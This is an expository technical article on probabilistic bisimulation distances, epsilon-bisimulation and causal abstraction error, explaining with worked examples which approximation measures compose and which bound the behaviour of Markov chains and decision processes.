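# Bisimulation distances and causal abstraction error: which measures of approximation compose and still bound behavior

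## What it means for one system to nearly match another

Engineers and scientists often replace a detailed model with a simpler one. A political scientist may track blocs of voters instead of individual people, and an engineer may ignore the inner workings of an alarm system and treat it as going off at random with a known probability. The simpler model is easier to analyse, but it is only useful if its predictions stay close to those of the detailed model. Two fields have developed mathematical measures of this closeness. Program verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and devices, compares how systems behave as they run, while causal modelling compares how they respond when somebody changes part of them from outside.

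Both fields started with exact agreement between two models and later moved to a number that is zero for a perfect match and grows as the models differ more. To be useful, this number should have two properties. Errors should combine, so that the error of the whole can be bounded from the error of each small replacement. A small number should also guarantee a small difference in behavior. A measure can easily have one property and lack the other. For example, a "distance" that is zero for every pair of systems has the first property but not the second.

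### Labelled Markov chains and bisimulation

A labelled Markov chain is a set of states, each with a label and fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state. An observer sees the labels but not the states. *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (Banse, Abate and Jungers, 2025) uses an example from Andrei Markov, who counted how often vowels and consonants follow one another in *Eugene Onegin*. His chain has a vowel state and a consonant state, and running it produces a random string of the two labels, called a trace. To find the probability of a finite trace, one multiplies the probabilities along each path of states that produces it and adds the results.

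Probabilistic bisimulation is the standard notion of an exact match between states. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives what it calls the standard definition, in which a bisimulation sorts states into classes. Any two states in the same class must have the same label and the same total probability of moving into any given class. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class.

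A printer has two states labelled "ready", s and t. From s it moves with probability ½ to a state u labelled "printing" and with probability ½ to a state v labelled "jammed". From t it moves with probability ¼ to each of two "printing" states, u₁ and u₂, and with probability ½ to v. Once it reaches a printing or jammed state, it stays there. Then {s, t}, {u, u₁, u₂} and {v} are classes of a bisimulation, because s and t both give probability ½ to the printing class and ½ to the jammed class. The extra printing state reachable from t makes no observable difference.

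An equivalent definition uses couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution that has them as its marginals. The definition requires a coupling that matches only outcomes in the same class. In the printer, one such coupling matches u with u₁ at probability ¼, u with u₂ at probability ¼, and v with itself at probability ½. Deng and Du (2018) prove the equivalence in *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation*. The coupling definition is the one that generalizes to distances.

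Bisimilar states give every trace the same probability, but states that do so are not always bisimilar. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, give an example of two start states that both produce the labels a, a, b half the time and a, a, c the other half. The first start state moves to a state from which b and c are equally likely. The second moves with equal probability to a state that always leads to b or to one that always leads to c. The start states are not bisimilar because the first step from the second one already determines whether b or c will follow, while the first step from the other does not.

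### Causal models and interventions

In a causal model, as defined in *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), some variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that computes its value from the rest. A context is a setting of the outside variables. In the acyclic models studied there, the context determines the values of all the other variables. A probability distribution over contexts makes the model probabilistic. An intervention sets chosen variables to fixed values by replacing their equations with constants, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

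A causal model must be right both when a value is observed and when it is forced. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, describe a room with two air conditioners and a thermometer that somebody reads at noon. A high reading is evidence about how the air conditioners were set that morning, but if somebody has taped the needle in place, the same reading is no evidence about those settings.

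Beckers and Halpern use an election to illustrate how to compare two causal models. In the detailed model, 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign runs one, both or neither of two advertisements. The simpler model keeps the advertisements, the vote totals of three groups of 33 people, and the winner. An abstraction map, a function from the states of the detailed model to the states of the simpler one, adds up the votes. One can predict the effect of an advertisement by running it in the detailed model and then adding up the votes, or by running it in the simpler model directly. The abstraction is exact if both methods give the same distribution for every allowed intervention, and causal abstraction error is the distance between the two results.

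The example allows interventions only on the advertisements, because forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no clear counterpart in a model that contains only group totals.

### Why exact matching is too strict

Bisimulation and exact abstraction both require equal probabilities, and estimated probabilities are almost never equal. Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999), in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, objected that a slight change in the probabilities is enough to make two systems non-bisimilar. Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016), in *Compositional bisimulation metric reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi*, trace the problem to probabilities that come from statistical sampling or from a specification that a real device meets only roughly. For example, a person who tosses a fair coin 1,000 times gets exactly 500 heads only about 2.5 percent of the time. Any other count gives a model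 that is not bisimilar to the real coin, whether the estimated probability of heads is 0.501 or 0.9.

Two states can also be bisimilar under estimated probabilities but behave very differently under the true ones. Verification tools merge bisimilar states to shrink a model, and Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* that this may be dangerous when the probabilities are approximate.

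The usual remedy is a pseudometric, a distance that is zero from any state to itself, the same in both directions, and never greater than the total distance by way of a third state (the triangle inequality). Unlike an ordinary metric, it may be zero between different states, so it can treat bisimilar states as the same. The bisimilarity distance, which verification researchers use most, is zero when two states are bisimilar and positive otherwise.

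### Four ways to compare two distributions

Most of these measures depend on comparing two probability distributions. For a Markov chain, these may be distributions over next states or over whole traces; for causal models, there is a pair of distributions for each intervention. To see how the common ways of comparing distributions differ, let p be a fair coin and q a bent coin that lands heads with probability ¾.

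Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For a countable set of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation (TV) between the two coins is ½(¼ + ¼) = 0.25. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, list equivalent forms. If every outcome earns between 0 and 1 point, the two expected scores differ by at most the total variation. Total variation is also the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the paired outcomes differ, so however one links the two coins, they disagree at least a quarter of the time. Bian and Abate also interpret it as a guessing game. Somebody secretly picks one of two sources by a fair toss and shows a single sample from it. The best possible guesser names the correct source with probability ½ + ½TV, which is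 0.625 for the coins.

The Kantorovich distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, takes account of how far apart the outcomes themselves are. It needs a ground distance d between outcomes, and it is the smallest expected ground distance between matched outcomes over all couplings:

K(p, q) = min over couplings ω of Σ d(x, y) ω(x, y)

Deng and Du connect the Kantorovich distance to Gaspard Monge's 1781 problem of how best to shovel a pile of sand into a hole of the same volume. To turn a fair coin's distribution into that of a coin that lands heads with probability ¾, the best plan moves ¼ of the probability from tails to heads and leaves the rest in place. The distance is 0.25 if heads and tails are 1 apart, the same as total variation, and 2.5 if they are 10 apart.

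With more outcomes, Kantorovich distance and total variation can differ sharply. Suppose one thermometer always reads 20.0 degrees and another always reads 20.1. Their Kantorovich distance is 0.1 degrees, but their total variation is 1, the maximum, because a reading of exactly 20.0 is certain for one and impossible for the other. A small Kantorovich distance limits the difference in expected value only for 1-Lipschitz scores, which change no faster than the ground distance.

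Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.208 bits from the fair coin to the bent one and 0.189 bits in the other direction, so the order matters. The divergence also violates the triangle inequality, as Gibbs and Su point out. If a third coin lands heads with probability 0.95, the divergence from the bent coin to the third is 0.325 bits. The two steps add up to 0.53 bits, but the divergence directly from the fair coin to the third is 1.20 bits. The divergence is infinite if some outcome is possible under p and impossible under q, as when q is a double-headed coin. It still bounds total variation. *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013) relates the two through Pinsker's inequality, by which total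 variation is at most the square root of half the divergence in natural logarithms.

Jensen–Shannon distance is also based on information, but it is symmetric, never exceeds 1 and obeys the triangle inequality. Rischel and Weichwald define it through another guessing game. A fair coin toss selects p or q, and the player sees one sample from the selected distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the number of bits the sample carries about which distribution was selected, and the distance is its square root. When p and q are the two coins, the sample is heads with probability 0.625, so its uncertainty is 0.9544 bits. Knowing which coin was selected reduces the average uncertainty to 0.9056 bits. The difference is 0.049 bits, so the distance is about 0.22.

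### Three senses of "compose"

Researchers use the word "compose" for at least three different ways of combining errors.

Suppose one team reduces a full model to a medium one, and another team later reduces the medium model to a small one. Errors compose across levels if the errors of these two steps bound the error between the full model and the small one. Rischel and Weichwald want any measure of causal error to have this property, because people develop models step by step and often have only the previous version to compare against. If all three models describe the same outcomes, the bound follows from the triangle inequality. If each has its own variables, the maps between them matter too, because a map that stretches distances can magnify an error as it passes to the simpler model. A nonexpansive map avoids this because it never increases the distance between two points.

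Errors compose along steps if the errors of the single steps bound the error of the whole run. The steps can be those of a single system as it runs, or the layers of a neural network that a signal passes through. A Markov chain is defined by its one-step probabilities, which are the easiest for an engineer to compare. But the engineer more often wants to know something like the probability of reaching a failure state within 100 steps, an example given by Bian and Abate.

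Composition in context concerns parts of a larger system. Desharnais and colleagues considered a component of a telephone exchange that detects hardware malfunctions and very nearly meets its ideal specification. They asked whether the exchange with the real component still approximates the exchange with the ideal one, and called parts that pass this test "approximately intersubstitutable". Gebler and colleagues required more generally that the distance between two parts limit the distance between the systems that contain them. This is hard to guarantee because a surrounding system can copy a part or run it repeatedly, and so amplify a small flaw.

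### What it means to bound behavior

An error bounds behavior if a small error guarantees that the probability of every event of interest, or the expected value of every score of interest, is nearly the same in both systems. In *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, Chen and Kiefer (2014) study the total variation distance between the infinite traces of two chains. This is the most demanding case because it covers every event. If the distance is 0.02 and one chain has a 10 percent chance of ever reaching a deadlock, the other chain's chance is between 8 and 12 percent.

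A narrower guarantee is often enough, such as one that covers only events settled within k steps. Banse and colleagues therefore require that a bounded distance imply a bounded error for every property in a given class. They also require that the distance shrink to zero as the approximations converge to the original. A useful distance must meet both requirements, because either one alone can be met trivially. A distance that is always 1 meets the first, since no two probabilities differ by more than 1, and a distance that is always 0 meets the second.

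For causal models, the guarantee must also hold under every intervention of interest. A small average error does not ensure this. If error is measured from 0 to 1, a simple model that is exactly right under 99 interventions and completely wrong under one has an average error of only 0.01, but its error under that one intervention is 1.

### Two components

Consider two components of a machine, A and B. A has one state, labelled "working", and stays in it forever. B also starts in a state labelled "working", but at each step it moves with probability 0.01 to a state labelled "failed", which it never leaves. This pair is modelled on an example in Fatmi and colleagues' 2025 paper, which compares a coin rigged to show heads with a very biased coin tossed until it lands tails.

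Each component is also a simple causal model, with one variable per step for whether the component is working and a mechanism that sets each variable from the one before it. Repairing B at step 50 is an intervention that forces that step's variable to "working". From step 51, B's mechanisms set the variables again.

An engineer who wants to use A as a simplified model of B might want to know whether the component is working after the next step, whether it survives a mission of fixed length, or whether it ever fails. They might also want to know what share of the time it works, or what happens to a larger machine that contains several copies of it.

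## From exact bisimulation to a distance between states, 1989 to 2005

Kim Larsen and Arne Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation in 1989, along with a logic for describing states. A typical formula is true of a state if the next step leads, with probability at least q, to a state where some other formula holds. Every formula is either true or false of a given state, so a small error in a probability can change its truth value.

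Fatmi and colleagues trace the idea of using a distance instead of exact bisimulation to a 1990 paper by Alessandro Giacalone, Chi-Chang Jou and Scott Smolka. Desharnais, Gupta, Radha Jagadeesan and Prakash Panangaden defined the bisimilarity distance in 1999. They gave each formula a number between 0 and 1 in place of a truth value, and defined the distance between two states as the largest difference in value over all formulas. Between 2001 and 2005, Franck van Breugel and James Worrell developed a definition based on the Kantorovich distance. It gives the same numbers, is easier to calculate with, and is now the usual definition.

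### A distance defined in terms of itself

If two states have different labels, their bisimilarity distance is 1. If they have the same label, it is the Kantorovich distance between their next-state distributions, with the bisimilarity distance itself as the ground distance:

d(s, t) = 1 if the labels of s and t differ

d(s, t) = min over couplings ω of Σ d(u, v) ω(u, v) otherwise

In *Coalgebraic Behavioral Metrics*, Baldan, Bonchi and colleagues (2018) give a one-step example. One state leads to success or failure with probability ½ each, and another leads to success with probability ½ + ε and to failure with probability ½ − ε. Success and failure are 1 apart. The best coupling pairs success with success and failure with failure, except for a probability of ε that pairs failure with success, so the two starting states are ε apart.

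In most chains the equations refer to one another, and they can have more than one solution. For two identical components that both stay "working" forever, the equation reduces to d = d, which every number satisfies. The definition therefore takes the smallest solution, called the least fixed point, which here is 0. Starting with every distance at 0 and applying the equations repeatedly gives distances that never decrease and that converge to the least fixed point.

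In *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric Without Discount for Probabilistic Systems* (2008), van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell work through a chain that can be reduced to four states, w, x, y and z. States w, x and y are labeled "running", and z is labeled "halted". From w the chain moves to x with probability 0.4 and to y with probability 0.6. From x it moves to w with probability 0.7, to y with probability 0.1 and to z with probability 0.2. It never leaves y or z.

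The first round separates states only by label, so z is now at distance 1 from the other three states, which are still at distance 0 from one another. Because y always stays where it is, there is only one coupling when y is compared with another state, and the distances satisfy d(w, y) = 0.4 d(x, y) and d(x, y) = 0.2 + 0.7 d(w, y).

Computing d(w, x) requires choosing a coupling. The chain moves from x to z with probability 0.2, which adds 0.2 to the total whatever state the coupling pairs with z. The optimal coupling pairs z with x, because x would otherwise have to be paired with another state at a greater distance than y would. It also pairs y with itself at probability 0.1, x with w at 0.2, and y with w at 0.5. This gives d(w, x) = 0.2 + 0.2 d(w, x) + 0.5 d(w, y).

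| Round | d(w, y) | d(x, y) | d(w, x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.256 | 0.288 |
| 5 | 0.102 | 0.256 | 0.298 |
| 6 | 0.102 | 0.272 | 0.311 |
| Limit | 0.111 | 0.278 | 0.319 |

The limits are 1/9, 5/18 and 23/72. They obey the triangle inequality, since 23/72 is less than 1/9 + 5/18 = 28/72. For models that share a set of labels, the triangle inequality already gives composition across levels, because one can put the states of all the models into a single chain.

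### Two copies running together

The same distance can be described without fixed points. Two copies of the chain, one started in s and the other in t, move at the same time. A coupling at each pair of states links their moves, but each copy on its own still follows the original probabilities. Chen, van Breugel and Worrell (2012), in *On the Complexity of Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity*, prove that the bisimilarity distance is the smallest probability, over all choices of couplings, that the copies ever show different labels at the same moment. In the example, a copy started in y shows "running" forever, so it differs from a copy started in w only if the copy started in w halts. The probability of halting from w is 1/9, which is the distance in the table.

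If an event happens in one copy's trace and not in the other's, the two traces must differ somewhere. The probability of any event, including one that depends on the whole infinite trace, therefore differs between s and t by at most the bisimilarity distance d(s, t). This means d(s, t) bounds the total variation distance between the two trace distributions. The bisimilarity distance also composes along steps, because it bounds the whole run using only couplings of single steps.

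The bound can be loose. A copy started in w can halt only after an even number of steps, and one started in x only after an odd number. They share only the trace that runs forever, which has probability 8/9 from w and 13/18 from x. The total variation is therefore 1 − 13/18, or 0.278, while the bisimilarity distance is 0.319. The distance is larger because a coupling has to link the next moves without using information about how either run will end.

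In Bian and Abate's more extreme example, the two start states give every trace the same probability, so their total variation is 0, but their bisimilarity distance is ½. After one step, whether one copy goes on to b or to c is already settled, and the other copy then differs from it half the time, however the moves are linked. Deng, Du and Gebler (2018), in *Modal Characterisations of Behavioral Pseudometrics*, calculate the same distance for a pair of states with this structure.

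### The value of every formula

The logical definition explains what the distance measures beyond traces. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, formulas take their values as follows:

- A label has the value 1 in states that carry it and 0 in all others.
- "φ or ψ" takes the larger of the two values, and "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ.
- "φ minus q" lowers the value of φ by a fixed number q, but never below 0.
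- "Next φ" is the expected value of φ after one step.

The formula "next (next b or next c)" accounts for the whole distance of ½ between the two start states in Bian and Abate's pair. Its value is the probability that someone who sees the state after one step, and makes the best possible guess, correctly predicts whether b or c comes next. That probability is ½ from the start state whose first step leaves the outcome open and 1 from the other. An observer who sees only labels cannot measure this difference.

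Deng and colleagues prove by induction that a formula's values at two states never differ by more than the distance between the states. "Not" keeps the size of the difference the same, and lowering both values by q cannot increase it. The proof for "next" uses another form of the Kantorovich distance, the largest difference in expected score over all nonexpansive (1-Lipschitz) scores.

Baldan and colleagues use an example to explain why the two forms agree. Three coffee-roasting plants, each with its own café, are 3, 4 and 5 units apart, and one of them produces more coffee than its café needs. The owner's cheapest delivery plan costs 2.1 per unit of total production. A haulage firm offers to buy coffee at one plant and sell it at another, at prices that never differ by more than the cost of transport. The firm's maximum profit is also 2.1 per unit of total production, with prices of 0 at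 the plant with the surplus and 3 and 5 at the others. In the induction, the value of φ corresponds to the price. If φ is nonexpansive, its expected values after one step differ by at most the Kantorovich distance between the next-state distributions.

A finite formula covers only finitely many steps. Chen and colleagues report that adding operators for unlimited repetition does not change the distance. These operators can express the probability of ever reaching a label or of visiting it infinitely often. Fatmi and colleagues point out that if two states are 0.05 apart and an engineer can tolerate an error of 0.1, a verification tool needs to evaluate each formula in only one of them.

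### The two components without discounting

Component A from the previous section works forever, and component B fails with probability 0.01 at each step. A's next state is certain, so there is only one coupling and the equation is

d(A, B) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × d(A, B)

The only solution is 1. B is certain to fail eventually and A never fails, so no smaller number could bound the difference for every event. However, the distance would also be 1 if B failed only once in a million steps, so it doesn't help an engineer who only needs a machine to run for an afternoon.

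The intermediate rounds of the calculation are more informative. After k + 1 rounds, the value for A and B is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is the smallest possible probability that linked copies of A and B differ within k steps. This value bounds how much the probability of any event settled within k steps can differ between A and B. For a 50-step mission it is 0.395, exactly the probability that B fails during the mission.

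### Discounting the future

Desharnais and colleagues also allowed for a discount factor c between 0 and 1, which multiplies the Kantorovich distance at each step. A difference in labels that first appears after t steps then counts cᵗ instead of 1. For the two components the equation becomes

d(A, B) = c × (0.01 + 0.99 × d(A, B)), so d(A, B) = 0.01c / (1 − 0.99c)

The distance is about 0.083 at c = 0.9, 0.50 at c = 0.99 and 0.91 at c = 0.999.

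Discounting makes the mathematics easier because the equations have a single solution and the rounds converge at a known rate. States are still at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar. As B's failure probability approaches zero, so does its discounted distance from A, but the undiscounted distance stays at 1 for any positive failure probability and drops to 0 only when that probability is zero.

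With discounting, however, a small distance no longer guarantees similar behavior at late steps. At c = 0.9, a third component that works for 49 steps and always fails at step 50 has a distance from A of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. This is one-sixteenth of B's distance from A, yet the third component never survives a 50-step mission, while B does about 60 percent of the time.

A discounted distance d still limits how much early behavior can differ. Any difference in labels that first appears within k steps has weight at least cᵏ, so the probability of an event settled within k steps can differ by at most d/cᵏ. At c = 0.9, this bound for A and B is 0.24 after 10 steps, where the true difference is 0.096. From step 24 onward the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the difference. At c = 0.99, it stays below 1 through step 69. An engineer who knows the length of the mission is therefore better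 off running the undiscounted calculation for that many steps.

### Decision processes and optimal values

Discounting is a more natural choice when the quantity of interest is discounted. A Markov decision process adds actions and rewards to a chain. An agent chooses an action in each state, and the state and action together determine its reward and its probability of moving to each next state. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest expected total reward the agent can collect from s, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ.

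The bisimilarity distance for these processes comes from Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2004. They scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and replaced the comparison of labels with a comparison of rewards:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ c_R |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T K(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

Here r is the reward, P is the next-state distribution, and K is the Kantorovich distance with d as its ground distance. The weights c_R and c_T add up to at most 1. If c_T is at least γ, optimal values obey the bound

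|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t) / c_R

The argument follows the standard way of computing optimal values, which starts with a value of 0 everywhere and looks one more step ahead in each round. Suppose the bound holds after some number of rounds. The next round adds a difference in immediate reward, which the first term of the distance accounts for, and a discounted difference in expected future value. The second term accounts for the latter because the values multiplied by c_R are nonexpansive by assumption.

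The natural weights are c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ. Suppose each component earns a reward of 1 for every step it works and nothing after it fails. With γ = 0.9, A has value 10 and B has value about 9.17. Their distance is 0.083, the same as before, and dividing it by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.83, which is exactly the difference in value. With γ = 0.99, the values are 100 and 50.25, and the bound is again exact.

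In a 2005 sequel, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) extended the distance to infinite state spaces, including continuous ones, and showed that optimal values still vary continuously with the distance.

The bound can become useless if the distance discounts the future more heavily than the task does. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) bounds the error in value from merging states that lie within ε of one another. If the distance's discount factor c_T is at least the task's discount factor γ, the error is at most 2ε / (c_R(1 − γ)), which goes to zero with ε. If c_T is smaller, the bound has a second term, 2(γ − c_T) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c_T)), which does not depend on ε. With γ = 0.99 and c_T = 0.9, that term is 180. No value can exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is useless even if the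 merged states are at distance 0.

Some tasks, such as reaching a goal or keeping a plant running indefinitely, have no natural discount. Differences in reward can then accumulate without limit, whereas a difference in labels counts only once. The undiscounted reward-based distance between A and B is infinite, because B falls another unit behind at every step after it fails. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, define the distance for such tasks as the value of a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. An opponent picks an action in the other state and a coupling of the next states. The challenger earns the difference in reward, and play continues from the new pair. In the version that matches Ferns and colleagues' definition, the opponent must copy the challenger's action.

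Zurek and colleagues prove that this distance is finite if, under each action, the next-state distributions of any two states overlap by at least some α > 0. The opponent can then make the two copies meet with probability at least α in each round, after which they earn the same rewards, so the distance is at most the largest difference in reward divided by α. Zurek and colleagues also give an example in which every state can be reached from every other, but all distances between different states are infinite. The only actions are to move one way around a circle or to stay put, and the challenger can keep the copies apart forever by switching which one it controls. Where the distances are finite, they bound differences in optimal total reward.

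### What it costs to act on the simpler model

People usually merge states to plan with the smaller process, so they need to know how good the resulting plan is in the original one. The plan's regret is the reward it loses there compared with the best plan. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds*, a 2025 paper, gives what it describes as the first regret bounds for plans based on approximate bisimulation. It compares a naive way of carrying a plan back to the original process with a smarter one, and proves a strictly better bound for the smarter one, which also performed much better in experiments on randomly generated decision processes.

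The paper attributes part of this advantage to the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. If two actions have values of 10 and 9, an error of up to 0.4 in each estimate cannot change which one looks better. The same error can reverse the choice if the values are 10 and 9.9, though a single wrong choice then loses only 0.1 in value.

Small losses can still add up over many episodes. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) constructs a process with four states and merges two whose best actions differ, which leaves the rewards exactly right but changes the transition probabilities by a small amount η. An agent that sees only the merged state chooses correctly half the time, and each wrong choice reduces its chance of entering a rewarding state by η/2. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the regret of a standard learning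 algorithm that sees all four states grows roughly with the square root of that number. The agent's loss per episode is proportional to η and to the square of the episode's length, so a better approximation reduces it but more experience does not.

### How hard the distance is to compute

Each round of the calculation solves a transport problem for every pair of states. For a decision process with n states and m actions, Ferns and colleagues estimate the work at about m n⁴ log n operations per round, so a process with a thousand states needs more than a trillion operations per round. With discounting, the error after k rounds is at most cᵏ. Getting within 0.01 of the true distance takes at most 44 rounds at c = 0.9 and 459 at c = 0.99.

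Without discounting, the number of rounds has no such limit. Chen and colleagues give an example with the same structure as A and B, in which the failure probability is 2⁻ᵐ. The true distance is 1, but after k rounds the calculated distance is at most k × 2⁻ᵐ. With m = 30, a million rounds give a result below 0.001. The calculation approaches the true distance from below, so stopping early gives a result that does not bound the behavior of the whole run.

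Van Breugel and colleagues published the first way around this in 2008, solving a problem that had been open since 1999. Their algorithm replaces the repeated rounds with checks on whether any distance function that satisfies the necessary inequalities puts the two states within a given distance of each other. Each check halves the range in which the true distance can lie. The checks take so much computation that the method could handle only small examples.

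Chen and colleagues then gave an algorithm that computes the bisimulation distance exactly in polynomial time. It first finds the bisimilar pairs and sets their distances to 0, which leaves the equations with a single solution, and then finds that solution by linear programming. They also showed that deciding whether two states are bisimilar is P-hard, so using many processors in parallel is unlikely to speed it up dramatically. The total variation distance between traces gives a tighter bound, but computing it is NP-hard.

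Later work has tried to make the computation faster in practice. Bacci, Bacci and colleagues, in *On-the-Fly Exact Computation of Bisimilarity Distances*, describe a prototype that computes exact distances without first exploring the whole chain. Zurek and colleagues applied strategy iteration, a standard method for solving games, to ten random decision processes with a discount factor of 0.99. It converged much faster than repeated rounds for the same number of transport problems solved.

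## Tolerances on single steps and on estimated probabilities, 2007 to 2026

The bisimilarity distance between components A and B is 1 because B is certain to fail eventually in a run of unlimited length. In 2008 Josée Desharnais, François Laviolette and Mathieu Tracol proposed measuring only how much two systems can differ at each step. By that measure A and B are 0.01 apart, which is B's probability of failing at any one step. An engineer can check such a tolerance from the one-step probabilities alone, but then has to work out what it implies for a whole run.

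### ε-bisimulation

Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, state the definition for labelled Markov chains. An ε-bisimulation is a symmetric relation R that pairs every state with itself and never pairs states with different labels. For a set X of states, let P(s, X) be the probability of moving from s into X, and let R(X) be the set of all states that R pairs with some member of X. Every pair (s, t) in R must satisfy the following inequality for every set X:

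P(s, X) ≤ P(t, R(X)) + ε

If an ε-bisimulation R pairs states s and t, then for anything s may do next, the probability that t does something that matches it under R is at most ε lower than the probability that s does it. Two states are ε-bisimilar if some ε-bisimulation pairs them. When ε = 0, this is ordinary bisimilarity.

Let R pair A with B's working state. A keeps working with probability 1 and B with probability 0.99, so B falls short by 0.01. In the other direction, B fails with probability 0.01 and A with probability 0, again a gap of 0.01. A and B are therefore 0.01-bisimilar, and no smaller tolerance works.

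Spork and colleagues also prove an equivalent condition. Any two states paired in R must have a coupling of their next-state distributions that assigns probability at least 1 − ε to pairs in R. For exact bisimulation, this probability must be 1.

Unlike bisimilarity, ε-bisimilarity does not sort states into classes. Spork and colleagues give an example with states s₀ to sₙ, in which sᵢ moves to a goal with probability i/n. With n = 100, each state is 0.01-bisimilar to the next, but s₀ never reaches the goal and s₁₀₀ always does. A verification tool that merged every pair of neighbors would merge all 101 states into one.

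The tolerances do add up, however. Suppose R₁ pairs s with t at tolerance ε₁, and R₂ pairs t with u at tolerance ε₂. Applying the inequality twice gives

P(s, X) ≤ P(t, R₁(X)) + ε₁ ≤ P(u, R₂(R₁(X))) + ε₁ + ε₂

so s and u are (ε₁ + ε₂)-bisimilar. This is composition across levels. If B is itself a simplified model of a component that fails with probability 0.02 at each step, A approximates that component with a tolerance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which is exactly right.

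### From one step to many

The coupling condition also shows how the errors combine along steps. Start one copy of the chain in s and another in t. At each step, a suitable coupling keeps the two copies in paired states with probability at least 1 − ε, so they are still paired after k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. As long as they are paired, they show the same labels. The probability of any event settled within k steps therefore differs between s and t by at most

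1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

which is never more than kε. Bian and Abate proved this bound in 2017, for chains with continuous state spaces as well as finite ones.

For A and B, the bound equals the probability that B fails within k steps, which is 0.096 for 10 steps and 0.634 for 100. Bian and Abate use a pair of this form to show that no smaller bound in terms of ε and k holds for all chains. For any positive ε, the bound approaches 1 as k grows, so the tolerance alone gives no guarantee for a run without a time limit.

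The bound can be much too high for other pairs. Suppose component C fails with probability 0.01 at its first step and never fails after that. It is 0.01-bisimilar to A, just as B is, so the bound after 100 steps is again 0.634, because a single tolerance allows for the largest one-step difference at every step. The true difference is 0.01, which is also the bisimilarity distance between A and C.

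The undiscounted calculation from the previous section, run for k + 1 rounds, never gives a worse bound than 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, because it finds the best coupling for exactly k steps. The tolerance ε is more practical in that one number covers every time limit. It also makes it easier to build a simpler model, because a designer can choose ε first and then make the model fine enough to meet it.

Bian and Abate illustrate this with a weather model of a holiday resort, where the chance of rain depends on humidity, which can take any value from 0 to 1. They divide the humidity range into 1,000 intervals to get a finite model that is 0.001-bisimilar to the original. The finite model gives a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three. Over three steps, a tolerance of 0.001 per step guarantees an error of at most 0.003. The exact probability in the original model is 0.3658.

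### A weaker definition that gives no bound

Some papers use a definition that looks simpler, comparing P(s, X) with P(t, X) directly but only for closed sets X. A set is closed if it contains every state that R pairs with one of its members. The survey *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes* (Abate, 2011) defines approximate bisimulation this way. For exact bisimulation, closed sets are enough because they are unions of equivalence classes.

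Checking only closed sets is not enough when the tolerance is positive, as Bian and Abate later showed with a counterexample. It again uses a row of states t₀ to tₙ, where tᵢ moves to a goal with probability i/n and R pairs neighbors. Any closed set that contains one of these states must therefore contain them all. Two more states, s₁ and s₂, always move to tₙ and t₀ respectively. Both enter the closed set with probability 1, so the weaker definition matches them at a tolerance of 1/n. But s₁ is certain to reach the goal in two steps, and s₂ never reaches it.

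This pair does not satisfy the stronger definition. If X contains only tₙ, then R(X) contains only tₙ and its neighbor, and s₂ moves into R(X) with probability 0. Tolerances add up across levels under either definition, but only the stronger one limits how far behavior can differ.

### Runs that end on their own

Many systems have no fixed time limit but do stop eventually. Spork and colleagues describe a bound from control theory for the probability of ever reaching a goal. It requires a separate label for the states from which the goal is out of reach. If s and t are still ε-bisimilar with this label added, their probabilities of ever reaching the goal differ by at most

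ε × (expected number of steps until the run reaches the goal or a state with that label)

Suppose that at each step one component fails with probability 0.01 and retires in working order with probability 0.04, while a second fails with probability 0.02 and retires with probability 0.03. Each stops with probability 0.05 per step, so each runs for 20 steps on average. They are 0.01-bisimilar, so their probabilities of ever failing differ by at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, so they differ by exactly the bound. Spork and colleagues use a pair with the same structure to show that the bound cannot be improved in general.

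The bound does not help compare A and B. A can never fail and B can, so only A would have the extra label, and the two would no longer be ε-bisimilar for any ε below 1.

Spork and colleagues also define a weak ε-bisimulation, which ignores steps that leave the label unchanged and compares the probabilities of each possible next change. The bound then uses the expected number of label changes instead of the expected number of steps. For the two components that retire, the tolerance rises to 0.2 and the expected number of changes is 1, so the bound is still 0.2.

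### Continuous outputs and controls

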